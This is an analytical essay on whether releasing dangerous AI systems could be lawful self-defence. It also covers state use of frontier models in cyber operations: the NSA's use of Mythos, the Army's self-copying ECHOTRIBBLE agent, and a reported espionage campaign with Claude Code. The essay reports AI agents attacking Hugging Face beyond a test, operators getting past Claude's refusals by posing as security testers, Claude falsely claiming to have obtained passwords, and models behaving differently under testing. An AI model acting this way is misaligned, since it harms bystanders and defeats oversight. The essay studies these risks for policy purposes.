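The reply also holds only if releasing first would stop the rival from releasing. It might instead provoke the rival into releasing too, leaving people with two dangerous systems. If each had an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 19%. With more governments able to act alone, the one that most underestimated the danger could end up making the decision.

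A government that waits can also usually release the system later, perhaps after making it safer, but it may be unable to undo a release. Keeping that option matters less if a rival is about to sabotage the system or use its own. The case for releasing first is strongest when the rival is certain to act very soon, the rival's system is at least as dangerous, and releasing first would stop the rival. If the rival's project is secret, a government may struggle to establish any of these conditions.

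## Would self-defence justify the release in law?

A government that released a dangerous system to stop a rival would probably say that it had acted in self-defence. Under international law, it would have to show that it faced an armed attack, had no reasonable way to stop the attack without force, and used no more force than it needed. Comparing expected harms, as in the release-or-wait calculation, would not establish this. These rules govern operational use of a system, because merely offering a model to the public is not normally a use of force.

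### When may a state use force?

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that nearly every state has joined, forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. A state may still use force on another state's territory if the other state consents or the UN Security Council authorises it. Article 51 also preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that uses this right must report to the Council immediately, and the right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

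The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held in 1996 that these rules apply whatever weapon a state uses. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026), a cyber operation clearly counts as force if it physically harms people or property, for example by making aircraft crash. A growing number of states would also count an operation that only disables computers or deletes data, if its effects are similar to those of a conventional attack. The ICJ ruled in 1986 that an armed attack is more serious than other uses of force because of its scale and effects. The United States disagrees and treats any use of force as an armed attack.

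The victim of an armed attack must also meet the conditions of necessity and proportionality, which Roscini (2026) explains in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*. Force is necessary if the state has no reasonable alternative, such as negotiation, sanctions or cyber defences that fall short of force. The state need not try alternatives that it can reasonably expect to fail.

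Most lawyers judge proportionality by what it takes to stop the attack. Some compare the size of the response with the size of the attack, and the ICJ came close to this in a 2003 judgment. It found that the United States had acted disproportionately by destroying two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft after a mine severely damaged an American warship without killing anyone. Roscini prefers the majority view, because requiring a response to match the attack could deprive a state of the only defence that works. Necessity and proportionality both apply for as long as the fighting lasts, so a response that is lawful on the first day can become unlawful later.

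### Must a state wait for the first blow?

Lawyers disagree about anticipatory self-defence, which is force used before an expected attack has begun. The usual test comes from an incident in 1837, when British forces crossed from Canada and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was helping Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote in 1841 that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

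Scholars dispute whether this right survived the Charter. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, contrasts two leading scholars. Yoram Dinstein holds that Article 51 excludes preventive force. Thomas Franck considers it absurd to make a state wait for a first strike that might decide the war. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, regards the right to act against an imminent attack as widely recognised, while Roscini calls it debated. Roscini argues that the right, if it exists, covers only an attack that is unavoidable and so close that the state has no time to try anything else. He finds no legal basis for force against an attack that is merely possible.

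### Could AI forecasts justify acting earlier?

In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus Ad Bellum Necessity* (2022), Grimal and Pollard argue that AI could make it lawful to act against a threat that is not imminent, though they admit that this is controversial. In their example, a state foresees in 2021 an attack that may come in 2029. The state can hardly call force its last resort, because it has eight years to try something else. They propose that an AI system could work through every possible sequence of events, as a chess engine does, and apply the last-resort test to the situation it forecasts for 2029. The state could then act at once if acting early would cause less harm, including harm after the war.

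Roscini replies that chess has two players and a limited set of moves, whereas international politics has countless variables. A forecast gives a probability, and a state that treats it as a certainty may attack a country that would never have broken the law. If an attack were certain but several years away, there would still be time for diplomacy. He also doubts that forecasters have enough data, because states have launched relatively few armed attacks since 1945 and the circumstances differed greatly. An adversary could also deceive the system with false data. In his view, a system that reported a 90% chance of attack would at least have to show what that figure was based on.

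His most technical objection is that programmers may be unable to turn ideas such as reasonableness and excessiveness into code. This objection has held up less well. It rests partly on a 2019 report's claim that AI systems could not reason abstractly, and the frontier models of 2026 can follow legal standards written in ordinary language without having them coded as yes-or-no rules. It is still uncertain how good their judgement would be. It would also be hard to check a forecast of war after acting on it, because the predicted attack would never come, whether or not the forecast had been right.

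Roscini does accept that AI could help officials find alternatives to force and estimate the damage from a response. Leys is more hopeful and argues that, with the right rules, autonomous weapons could reduce unintended escalation. Both discuss Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet submarine officer during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American ships were dropping practice depth charges nearby, and he refused to approve firing a nuclear torpedo because he did not believe the Americans were attacking. Neither author claims to know what a machine would have done in his place.

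### Limits on the weapon

A state acting in self-defence must also obey humanitarian law, the rules for conduct during war, which prohibit indiscriminate attacks. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, defines an attack as indiscriminate if the attacker does not aim it at a specific military target, or uses a weapon that cannot be aimed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The United States has not joined the protocol, but most lawyers think the ban on indiscriminate attacks binds every state.

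Article 36 of the protocol requires its members to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews weapons under its own policy. Reviewers of an AI agent would need to know which targets it selects, how far it can spread and whether its operators can stop it. They may not learn this from tests, because a model may behave differently when it is being tested. In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, Lubin argues that international law generally regulates peacetime preparations too weakly, even though design choices made years before a war can lead to violations during it.

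In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ considered a weapon whose effects are very hard to confine. It said that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether their use would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's very survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president's casting vote carried it. Roscini at one point cites the opinion as a finding that states can use nuclear weapons in such a case, but the Court left that question open. The Court also did not suggest that a state could invoke its survival without first having a valid claim of self-defence.

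The table applies these rules to three ways a government might release an AI system.

| Case | Is there an armed attack? | Claim against the attacker or rival | Claim against third states that suffer harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyber agent released during an armed attack | Yes | Can succeed if operators can direct and stop the agent | Weak |
| The same agent released to stop a rival's AI project | Almost certainly not | Self-defence fails, though sabotage short of force may be lawful | Fails |
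| A poorly understood system deployed before a rival's | Only if the rival is about to attack with its system | Very weak | Fails |

### A cyber agent released during an armed attack

Suppose one country is bombing another, and the victim releases an autonomous agent to disable the computers that guide the attacker's missiles. Because the attack has begun, the dispute about anticipatory self-defence does not matter, and lawyers presume that peaceful means would not be enough. If the agent attacks only military systems and its operators can stop it, the victim has a strong claim of self-defence.

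The self-defence argument weakens considerably if whoever released the agent cannot recall it. The right to use force ends when the victim has repelled the attack and faces no further one, or when the Security Council takes effective measures. An agent that kept working after that would be using force without a legal basis. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States partly because its operations against Nicaragua had continued long after any armed attack by Nicaragua could have been under way. Roscini therefore wants a person to be able to interrupt any AI system that uses force in self-defence.

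The agent might also spread to a third country and shut down a port there. That country has attacked nobody, so the victim state has no claim of self-defence against it. Courts often follow the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the UN's International Law Commission, but the Commission left open how a lawful act of self-defence affects the rights of third states. Some lawyers would let a state carry its defence into neutral territory if it could not otherwise halt the attack, but accidentally shutting down the port would not help halt it. Webster's letter also concerned harm inside a country at peace, and he demanded "a clear and absolute necessity" for it.

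The government might argue that it never meant to harm the port. Buchan examines whether a state breaches Article 2(4) when an AI system has forcible effects that nobody intended. Lawyers have written little about this because a state that fires a missile usually intends the damage and plainly causes it. But cyber operations can spread too quickly for an operator to intervene, as the NotPetya malware did in 2017.

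Humanitarian law also prohibits weapons whose effects the user cannot limit, so lack of intent would be a poor excuse for a government that knew it could not confine its agent. The ban may not apply if the agent only disabled computers, because lawyers disagree about whether disabling a computer without causing physical damage counts as an attack. That disagreement would not help the government if the port's cranes crushed someone.

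### The same agent released to stop a rival's AI project

Now suppose that nobody has attacked anyone, and the government sends the same agent into a rival's data centres to ruin a training run. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider whether China's AI development could give the United States a right of self-defence, and conclude that this development is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack or even a use of force. The ICJ's 1986 judgment supports their conclusion, because the court found that the only rules limiting a state's armaments are those the state has accepted.

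Corn and Jensen still think that some sabotage would be lawful because it would not count as force. Their main example is data poisoning, or secretly corrupting the data that a model learns from. Such an operation could break the rule against intervention if it coerced China in matters that are its own to decide. Whether it did would depend largely on what the saboteur meant to achieve, and a carefully designed operation might avoid breaking the rule. Some governments, including France, take the stricter view that a cyber operation can violate another state's sovereignty without force or coercion.

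This argument fits an autonomous agent badly. Corn and Jensen have precise tools in mind, whereas OpenAI's agents went from a hacking test to attacking a company outside the test. If an agent overheated equipment and started a fire, the operation could become a use of force with no armed attack to justify it. Many lawyers consider Stuxnet, software that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, a use of force, though Corn and Jensen note that no state has officially said so.

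Physical strikes on data centres face the same objection and others. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026), which discusses strikes on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, explains that an attacker must do everything feasible beforehand to verify that a data centre is a military target, and must treat it as civilian if the information is insufficient. The benefit may also be temporary. The forum post *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* describes a model in which even extensive attacks on computing power delay American or Chinese progress by only a handful of years. That might be enough time to negotiate, but a state that planned to strike again whenever its rival rebuilt would struggle to present this as defence against a particular attack.

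### Is a bid for superintelligence an act of aggression?

Supporters of deterrence by sabotage (MAIM) dispute that the saboteur strikes first. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies to RAND researchers who called such threats unilateral and coercive. It argues that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence is itself coercive and can count as an act of war. Sabotage could then be a proportionate response, especially if the rival's system might defeat nuclear deterrence.

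Other writers on AI risk go further and argue that deploying AGI would be an act of aggression even if it obeyed its makers perfectly. They reason that its owner could impose one set of values on billions of people who had no say, and could gain enough power to do so without an army. Countries that expected this might bomb the data centres first.

Critics reply that the same reasoning would condemn industrialisation, or any other technology that changed the world without everyone's consent. They also distinguish invention from conquest, since the inventors of the aeroplane did not bomb anyone. If many groups built AGI at about the same time, they might keep one another in check. Defenders of the argument accept that this would change the outcome, but their argument assumes a sudden leap that leaves one owner far ahead.

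How fast AI will advance is disputed, but the legal position is clearer. In 1974 the UN General Assembly defined aggression as the use of armed force by one state against another. A state would meet this definition by using the system to attack another state, but not by becoming more powerful, however alarming that is.

States could try to change the rules with a new treaty. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty against superintelligence. Yudkowsky had already proposed in 2023 that countries in such an agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air, an idea that MIRI's *Refining MAIM* compares with deterrence by sabotage. The draft treaty cites Article 51 and states that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. A member with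 credible evidence of a banned project could sabotage it, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military means, even in a country that had not joined the treaty.

The draft also limits the action, which must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the member must first try other steps, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The member may not seek territory or a change of government, and it must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. A council set up by the treaty would review the action, and members would agree not to retaliate.

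These safeguards would make abuse less likely, but they would not create a right to attack a country that had refused to join. A treaty cannot take away an outsider's rights, and the Charter prevails over conflicting treaties. The draft could therefore justify attacking an outsider only if Article 51 already permitted the attack. The draft also changes the meaning of imminence, because a member could act when banned development was imminent, even if an armed attack was not. Its duty to reduce civilian harm "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements" is looser than humanitarian law. The Security Council could authorise force against a project it judged a threat to peace, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

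### A poorly understood system deployed first

In the last case, a government learns that a rival will soon deploy an advanced system, and deploys its own against the rival first, without knowing what its own system will do. The rival's deployment is imminent, but an attack may not be, because the rival may mean to use the system for research, trade or its own defence. The government's claim that it faced an imminent danger would be more convincing only with strong evidence that the rival was about to use its system in an armed attack, for example to disable air defences before an invasion.

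Even then, the government would have to show that releasing its own system was necessary and proportionate. Release might be unnecessary if the government could warn the rival, disconnect vulnerable networks or reveal the plan. If it cannot predict what its system will do, it has no sound basis for saying that the system would stop the attack or that the damage would be acceptable. A weapons reviewer could not approve the system for the same reason.

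The ICJ's 1996 opinion provides little support for releasing a system that might threaten the survival of countries outside the dispute. Officials might cite the opinion and say that their own state's survival was at stake, and a rival about to attack with a superintelligent system could pose such a threat. But the court was considering weapons whose main effects states understood.

A government without a valid claim of self-defence could plead necessity, a separate excuse in the law of state responsibility. Under the International Law Commission's articles, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It must not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which the government owes the duty it is breaching, or of the international community as a whole. A government cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation, and necessity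 can never excuse aggression.

Hungary pleaded necessity after abandoning a dam project it had agreed with Czechoslovakia. The ICJ rejected the plea in 1997 because the environmental dangers were too uncertain and because Hungary had helped cause the situation. A government in an AI race would face both objections. It would be relying on a forecast of what a rival's system might do, and its own racing might have hastened the rival's deployment. If its system escaped control and damaged hospitals or power grids around the world, it would also have harmed the essential interests of countries that had threatened nobody.

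### A private person's system on foreign soil

The dangerous system might instead belong to a private person who runs it from another country. Some states claim they may use force in that country without its consent if the person's group has carried out an armed attack and the country is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat. Turkey made a similar argument for its operations in Iraq in 1996, and the United States relied on the doctrine when it killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. Terranova traces the doctrine to the law of neutrality and describes it as controversial.

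Lawyers have judged whether a host is unable to act by its efforts to prevent attacks from its territory, its response to earlier ones and its resources. Terranova expects advanced AI to leave many more states unable to act, particularly the poorest. Stronger states could then enter these countries repeatedly because of a technology that nobody there could control. She recommends dropping "unable" from the test, so that a state could use force without consent only if the host was unwilling to act. She also proposes more regulation of AI and investment in defences against it.

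Her proposal would leave a victim with fewer options if a weak government opposed the attacker but would not let foreign forces in. But a government that wants to stop the attacks can always ask for help, and its consent would make the operation lawful. If it refused all help while the attacks continued, the refusal might be evidence that it was unwilling to stop them.

Few AI incidents so far would come near the threshold for an armed attack. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, caused no known injuries or physical damage. If a system did cause deaths, the victim state would normally first ask the host state to cut off the servers. If the host state refused and the victim used force, Roscini's account of the law would limit that force to the attackers and exclude the host state's own infrastructure, unless the attackers were also using it or the host state was responsible for the attack.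 Limiting force to the attackers would be difficult in a commercial data centre with thousands of other customers. If the system had copied itself to several countries, the victim would need a separate justification for using force in each, and destroying the servers in one might not stop the attack.

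## How have governments used dangerous software and frontier models in secret?

The governments behind the best-known attacks with destructive software denied the attacks or refused to discuss them, and never told the UN Security Council that they had acted in self-defence. Three episodes from before today's frontier models show what can happen to such software after someone uses or loses it. There is much less evidence about governments' use of frontier models, and a good deal of it comes from unnamed officials and leaked documents.

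### Stuxnet, EternalBlue and NotPetya

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Its makers built it to damage the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. A security company in Belarus discovered it in June 2010, about a year after they had begun to spread it. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it may have broken about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed. Neither the United States nor Israel has admitted responsibility. In 2012 David Sanger of the New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that the two countries had built Stuxnet together to slow Iran's nuclear programme, and partly to persuade Israel's leaders that they did not need to bomb the plant.

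Stuxnet's makers tried to confine it. Its damaging code ran only on a particular arrangement of industrial equipment, and the worm was programmed to stop spreading on a fixed date in June 2012. But by September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 40% of them outside Iran. Few computers other than the intended targets came to much harm. Sanger's sources blamed a programming error for the worm's escape from Natanz, and said that President Obama let the operation continue after he learned of the escape.

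EternalBlue, code that exploits a flaw in Microsoft Windows, caused harm after the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost control of it. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. Microsoft published a fix in March 2017, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted the code online. On 12 May, somebody used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England, it disrupted at least 81 of 236 hospital trusts, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

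The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry. The NSA has never publicly acknowledged that EternalBlue was its own. In November 2017, however, the White House published the government's rules for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret, and defended keeping some flaws secret for intelligence work. The NSA did not intend the damage WannaCry caused, but it kept a dangerous tool and failed to guard it, as a company might with a model's weights. Leaked weights would be harder to deal with in one respect, because a Windows update protected any computer that installed it against EternalBlue, while no single update could protect people from everything a stolen model can do.

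NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. The attackers hid it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian firms used to file their taxes, and it spread partly through EternalBlue. It demanded a ransom, but victims who paid could not recover their data. It disabled banks and government offices in Ukraine, then spread through the internal networks of multinational companies with offices there. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and the drug maker Merck about $870 million. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, also reported an attack.

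The US and British governments took almost eight months to publicly blame the Russian military. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six officers of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, but none has stood trial. Russia denied involvement and so offered no justification. The attackers clearly meant to hurt Ukraine, but outsiders cannot tell whether they foresaw the damage elsewhere and accepted it or failed to think about it. They built in no limits like Stuxnet's. Merck's insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war, and the company had to sue them.

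### How an agent differs from a script

Each of these programs followed instructions that people had written in advance, so an analyst with a copy could study the code and work out what it would do on any given computer. WannaCry, for instance, stopped spreading if it could reach a certain web address, and a researcher halted most of the outbreak by registering that address.

An AI agent chooses its own steps and may choose different ones each time, so a test shows only some of what it might do. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had written an instruction to do so. Stuxnet's makers decided beforehand what damage it would do, so they could limit that damage to one arrangement of equipment. An agent's operators can restrict its tools and targets, but if they let it solve problems for itself, they will be less certain of what it will do.

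Agents also need a model to work, a weakness that worms lack. A frontier model runs on specialised chips in a data centre, so an agent inside someone else's network would normally have to keep contacting that data centre, and the data centre's operator could end the operation by switching off the model. A smaller model could travel with the agent but would probably be less capable.

### The NSA and Mythos

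The best-known case of a government secretly using a frontier model is the NSA's use of Claude Mythos. *US Cybersecurity Agency Uses Anthropic AI Model To Audit Government Software*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, cites an Axios report that the NSA had been using Mythos since at least April 2026. In early June, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to adapt the model and support its use.

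News outlets have summarised that report differently. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* says the NSA is using Mythos for offensive operations and that only the engineers' part in them is unclear. A Ukrainian account, *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях* (Сизов, 2026), notes that the newspaper relied on anonymous sources and says it is unclear whether the engineers or Mythos itself has taken part in live hacking. The NSA appears to be preparing Mythos for offensive work, which is part of the agency's job, but no public evidence establishes that it has used the model to break into a foreign network.

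It also matters how the NSA uses Mythos, because "offensive" could describe two kinds of use. An analyst might ask the model to find a flaw and then decide what to do with the answer, in which case the model never leaves the agency's computers. The NSA might instead run an agent based on Mythos inside a Chinese or Iranian network, which would be operational use.

Officials have disclosed little on the record. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a public event that the agency wanted "access to all the models", and that a person would always have to "double-, triple-check" what they produced. According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026), he did not say which models the NSA was using or whether any developer had given it an unreleased one. A June executive order lets developers voluntarily show qualifying models to federal officials for up to 30 days before other trusted partners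 get them, but Kosiba did not say whether any company had done so.

The same model is also used for defence. Three unnamed people told Reuters that CISA, the US cyber defence agency, was using Mythos to search government software for flaws, and two of them said it had already found many. Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model* reports that officials objected in the spring to giving about 70 more organisations access. They cited security, but one person familiar with the talks said some officials also feared that Anthropic would not have enough computing power to serve the government well. An agency that uses a model for attacks has a further reason to want few others to have it, since defenders could use it to find and fix the flaws the agency exploits.

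In June, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). FedScoop's *FBI sees Anthropic’s Mythos as a law enforcement challenge* explains that the administration had placed export controls on the model shortly after its release and lifted them after Anthropic and the government reviewed its safeguards. An intelligence agency that depends on a company's service can lose it because of a commercial dispute or another office's decision. That gives the agency a reason to want its own copy of the weights, which would also leave the developer less able to see its work.

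### The Army's plan for self-copying agents

On 16 July 2026, the day Hugging Face announced its break-in, the US government posted a notice on its contracting website inviting companies to propose a tool that could move through computer networks on its own and "neutralize" targets. Army Cyber Command runs the programme, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, and is developing the tool with an Army innovation centre and a defence nonprofit in Georgia. The Intercept obtained documents that the Army had given to possible contractors and described them in an article on 19 October.

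Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) summarises the Army's request for an agent whose main purpose is attack. The agent can neutralise a target by disabling it temporarily or permanently, or by deleting it. It should work even on networks with no internet connection, contact the Army as little as possible and delete itself at the end. Operators can set conditions at the start that determine what it attacks and where. According to the nonprofit's project page, the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". In one scenario the Army showed to companies in June, an agent on a laptop finds other devices on the network and makes copies of itself adapted to a tablet and two kinds of desktop computer.

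Stuxnet also copied itself and worked on isolated equipment, but the agent the Army wants would choose its own route. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, told The Intercept that such an agent might hit its target but also shut down an American water utility that it passed through because the adversary was hiding there. William Marcellino, a researcher at RAND, said that the military can trust a 19-year-old marine with live ammunition because the marine knows enough about the world to recognise when not to fire, and that current public AI lacks this knowledge.

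Nobody has confirmed that a working tool exists. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* reports that the programme is at an early prototype stage and that the Army held an event from 6 to 8 October to assess proposals. *ECHOTRIBBLE*, from the French site KultureGeek, adds that the Army considered 65 proposals, heard from five companies and chose one for a future contract. *Agenți AI care intră singuri în rețele* (2026), from Romania's Ziua News, gives 23 November as the deadline for a prototype. Help Net Security mentions neither the choice of a company nor the deadline, so both claims need better confirmation.

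The requirements may also be hard to combine. A tablet working offline cannot run a frontier model, and a smaller model may not be able to navigate an unfamiliar network. The Army could let the agent contact a distant data centre more, but that would make the agent easier to detect. These obstacles are likely to shrink as small models improve. Tom's Hardware mentions experiments by Anthropic in which agents set up a model on different hardware and replicated across a network.

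### Does a person still check the work?

A week before The Intercept published its account, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, described a more cautious policy. He told a conference on 12 October that the command was using AI agents to run, defend and attack networks, and that "All work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop". MeriTalk (2026) reports that Task Force Lexington had been building these agents since April, starting with a few specialist jobs. According to DefenseScoop, a news site about military technology, the command has 17 teams of agents that search the US military's own network every day.

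Eubank's statement and the ECHOTRIBBLE documents can both be true, since he was describing present work and the documents describe a tool the Army hopes to have. He also said the command would give agents more autonomy as they proved themselves. It decides "daily and weekly", task by task, whether to let an agent act alone. Extending autonomy in small steps has an advantage over a single large step because a commander can stop when something goes wrong, but the risks of the steps still add up.

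"Human in the loop" could mean that a person approves every action before the agent takes it, or that people check on the agents less often. Eubank also said that each team of agents checks in with people daily, which would be too late to stop an agent from attacking the wrong computer that morning. He did not say which kind of check applied to attacks.

The Army is already planning to drop case-by-case approval in network defence. Brandon Pugh, its principal cyber adviser, said at the same event that a programme called Project Griffin would let agents respond to intruders on their own, within limits an operator sets. He warned against letting "potential fears" slow the Army down, since hostile groups would use AI whatever the United States did. Pugh's argument again relies on what rivals will do, but it concerns tools that stay on the Army's own networks and therefore put fewer outsiders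 at risk.

Some of the Army's own specialists are less comfortable with AI agents. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point write that agents are changing cyber operations faster than the means of using them responsibly can develop. They call the result a "control deficit". In a DefenseScoop report on the Army's defensive agents, a speaker named Sok called the Hugging Face break-in a reality check and pointed out that agents with security flaws would give an adversary more to attack.

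### Who sets the limits, the developer or the Pentagon?

Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on classified government networks, and it held a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense. In February 2026, Small Wars Journal published a report that the department had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Early reports relied on unnamed sources and did not establish what Claude had contributed.

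Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the Defense Department demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful use", and that Anthropic declined. It also reports that on 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk, and that the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The NSA is part of the department, but its use of Mythos was exempt, according to The Decoder.

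Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. On 27 August, a federal judge in California set aside one designation, holding that the law was aimed at adversaries who commit sabotage and did not cover a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law in that case covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," and the majority held that Anthropic manipulated its product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks.

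The department makes a serious argument that commanders cannot plan around a tool that may refuse an order, and that in a democracy elected officials and the courts have a better claim than a company to decide what the armed forces may do. But training a model to refuse is also one of the main ways of making it safe, and other developers can see the consequences of Anthropic's refusal. The decision does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the federal government. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials disliked.

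*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that in this case the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov, its model for government, once it was in place. The court relied instead, according to the analysis, on Anthropic's training of the model and its theoretical ability to send updates. If Anthropic cannot reach a model on a classified network, it probably cannot watch how people use it either. Its limits on use would then depend on the contract and on whatever refusals remain from the model's training.

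The dispute was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

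Neither of Anthropic's two limits forbids hacking foreign networks, which may be why the company could help the NSA while fighting the Pentagon. It is less clear whether a self-directed program that deletes its targets would count as a fully autonomous weapon. Help Net Security does not name a model or developer in its account of ECHOTRIBBLE, so no one has yet had to decide this for Claude.

### What other states have done

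The most detailed public account of a state using a frontier model in a cyberattack comes from Anthropic. In November 2025 the company reported an espionage campaign that it had detected two months earlier and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, a programming agent that anyone could buy, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. To get past Claude's refusals, the operators pretended to work for a security company that was testing its clients' defences.

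Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Dotterrer and colleagues call it the first documented autonomous cyber attack, but the figures don't fully support that description, because people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. China rejected the accusation, and several security researchers criticised Anthropic for not publishing the technical evidence outsiders would need to check it.

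Russia's case involved a Chinese open-weight model. In July 2025 Ukraine's cyber defence agency described malicious software that sent requests to the model and carried out the commands it received in reply. The agency linked the software with moderate confidence to a group run by the GRU. The software made little use of AI by the standards of 2026. The model ran on Hugging Face's servers, so the company could have cut off the attackers' access.

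Allied governments also use commercial models in secret. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that Israel's military had greatly increased its use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI during the war in Gaza, including to transcribe and translate intercepted messages. That September, Microsoft ended some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after press reports about mass surveillance of Palestinians.

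The state did not need a secret model in any of these cases. The public knows about the Chinese group largely because it used a commercial product, which let Anthropic see the requests, close the accounts and warn the targets. A government running its own copy of a comparable model would have left no such records with a developer. China and Russia may have programmes like ECHOTRIBBLE, but no leak has given outsiders a similar view of them.

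### How close is this to releasing a dangerous system?

The table sets out how much of the public evidence comes from people willing to be named.

| Activity | Basis of the public account | Human control | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA's work with Mythos | Mostly unnamed sources | An official says people check what models produce | Use in live hacking |
| ECHOTRIBBLE | Army documents and a public notice | The Army wants as little as possible | A working tool |
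| Army Cyber Command's present agents | Its commander, speaking publicly | A person "in the loop" on all work | Whether approval comes before each action |
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Anthropic's own report | A few decisions in each campaign | Independent proof of China's role |

If Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign is right, states have already used AI agents operationally against other people's networks. This was dangerous to the organisations attacked, but far from a government deliberately taking a serious risk of global catastrophe. ECHOTRIBBLE would come closer, because it would combine attack, self-copying and little supervision. The strongest models known to be in government hands are not known to copy themselves through foreign networks, and the one programme known to be aimed at that ability has no confirmed product.

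The more immediate danger is an accident on the scale of NotPetya, which needed no AI. An AI agent could cause one if its operators misjudged where it would spread, and its makers might find it harder than Stuxnet's makers did to guarantee that it wouldn't harm bystanders' computers. Whether such an operation would be lawful depends on the rules of self-defence and humanitarian law, but a victim would first have to find out who was responsible.

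Because of secrecy, outsiders do not know which safeguards agencies have removed from the models they use, what tests an AI agent must pass before it may attack, or whether anyone can stop an agent that has lost contact. They also cannot count the failures. The public knows about the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic mainly because the companies chose to publish them. An intelligence agency whose AI agent strayed into a hospital's network would have strong reasons to say nothing, and the hospital might see only an unexplained breakdown.

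## How would a person acting for profit differ from a government?

An intelligence agency whose AI agent damaged a hospital's network could invoke secrecy laws and claim to have acted for its country. Someone who released a dangerous system for money could do neither. But that person might need fewer people to agree than a government would, and strangers would suffer most of the harm.

The owner of a frontier company can order it to release a model. An insider, such as an engineer, can copy a model or misuse it but has to hide this from the company. A criminal has to steal a model, buy a stolen copy or download an open-weight model. The three differ in what they stand to lose and who could stop them.

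### Owners who cannot be outvoted

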